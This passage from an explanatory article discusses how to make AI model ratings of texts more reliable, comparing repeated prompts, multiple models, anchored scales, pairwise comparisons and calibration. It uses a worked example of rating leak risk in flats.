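Repeating one prompt is usually a poorer use of money than varying the prompt and the model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 texts. It uses a reliability coefficient that would be 1 if prompts, models and noise never changed the order of the texts. Five runs of one prompt on one model raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. These figures depend on how much variation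 Kishore put into the simulation, so a real system needs its own pilot. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge model 44%, so adding judges would help far more than adding wordings.

Averaging over models assumes that they measure the same thing. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several qualities, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. For sentiment, the figure was 74%. The researchers conclude that testers have to check in each case whether combining models improves reliability.

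An anchored scale gives the model an example for some of the numbers, such as "20: strong smell, but a working detector is silent". This can reduce differences in overall harshness between models, and scored examples helped GPT-5 with the best clock drawings. However, people must agree on the examples, and the model may use only the anchored numbers. With anchors at 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100, that would turn the evidence-following rater's 2 and 8 into 0, making steps 1 and 2 indistinguishable.

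Asking which of two flats is more likely to have a leak avoids the rating scale. This can reveal small differences that a rounded score hides, and a model's general tendency to rate risks high or low no longer matters. But 100 cases form 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 calls if each pair appears in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first option. The result is a ranking, which doesn't show whether the top flat has a 90% chance of a leak or a 9% chance. Trigger words can also still affect the result, since a model that reacts to "leak" can pick the message that contains it.

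The last remedy is to correct the ratings using cases whose outcomes are known. If 29% of flats rated 50 turn out to have leaks, the developer replaces 50 with 29. This requires enough known cases at each rating, and the developer has to repeat it after a model update. The correction also can't separate cases that the model rated the same. In wordings A to C, for example, the trigger-word rater gives 50 to steps 1 to 4. If the true probabilities are 2%, 8%, 20% and 85% and the steps are equally common, the corrected rating is 29 for all four, which is right on average but far too low for a flat whose detector is sounding.

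### Why steadier ratings can respond less

Some remedies reduce the effect of wording by reducing every change in the rating. Suppose a developer moves all ratings halfway towards 50. The trigger-word rater's 30-point shift falls to 15 points, and repeat noise halves. But the evidence-following rater's range from step 1 to step 5 also halves, from 94 points to 47. The share of variation due to severity stays the same for both raters because all differences shrink by the same proportion. If a report gave only the wording shift, this would look like an improvement.

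Instructions can have the same effect. Telling a model not to react to alarming words may stop it from reacting to "leak alarm", but may also weaken its response to "hissing", which is alarming because it is evidence of a leak.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) altered 50 programming problems, sometimes by deleting words and sometimes by changing a decisive one, such as "max" to "min". The models often ignored both kinds of edit and solved the original problem. An invariance test would have counted this as a strength, even where the edit should have changed the answer.

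Lowering the temperature makes a model's ratings more consistent but not safer. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on symptom descriptions in Japanese. A setting that nearly eliminated randomness made the model's answers more reproducible, but the model still under-triaged urgent cases.

Steadiness and responsiveness don't always conflict. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that some models that match captions to images stayed steady when a caption was reworded and responded strongly when its meaning changed, while others did badly on both. A developer who adds a remedy should therefore rerun the whole test and keep the remedy only if it reduces the shift from wording by a larger proportion than it reduces the difference between steps 1 and 5.
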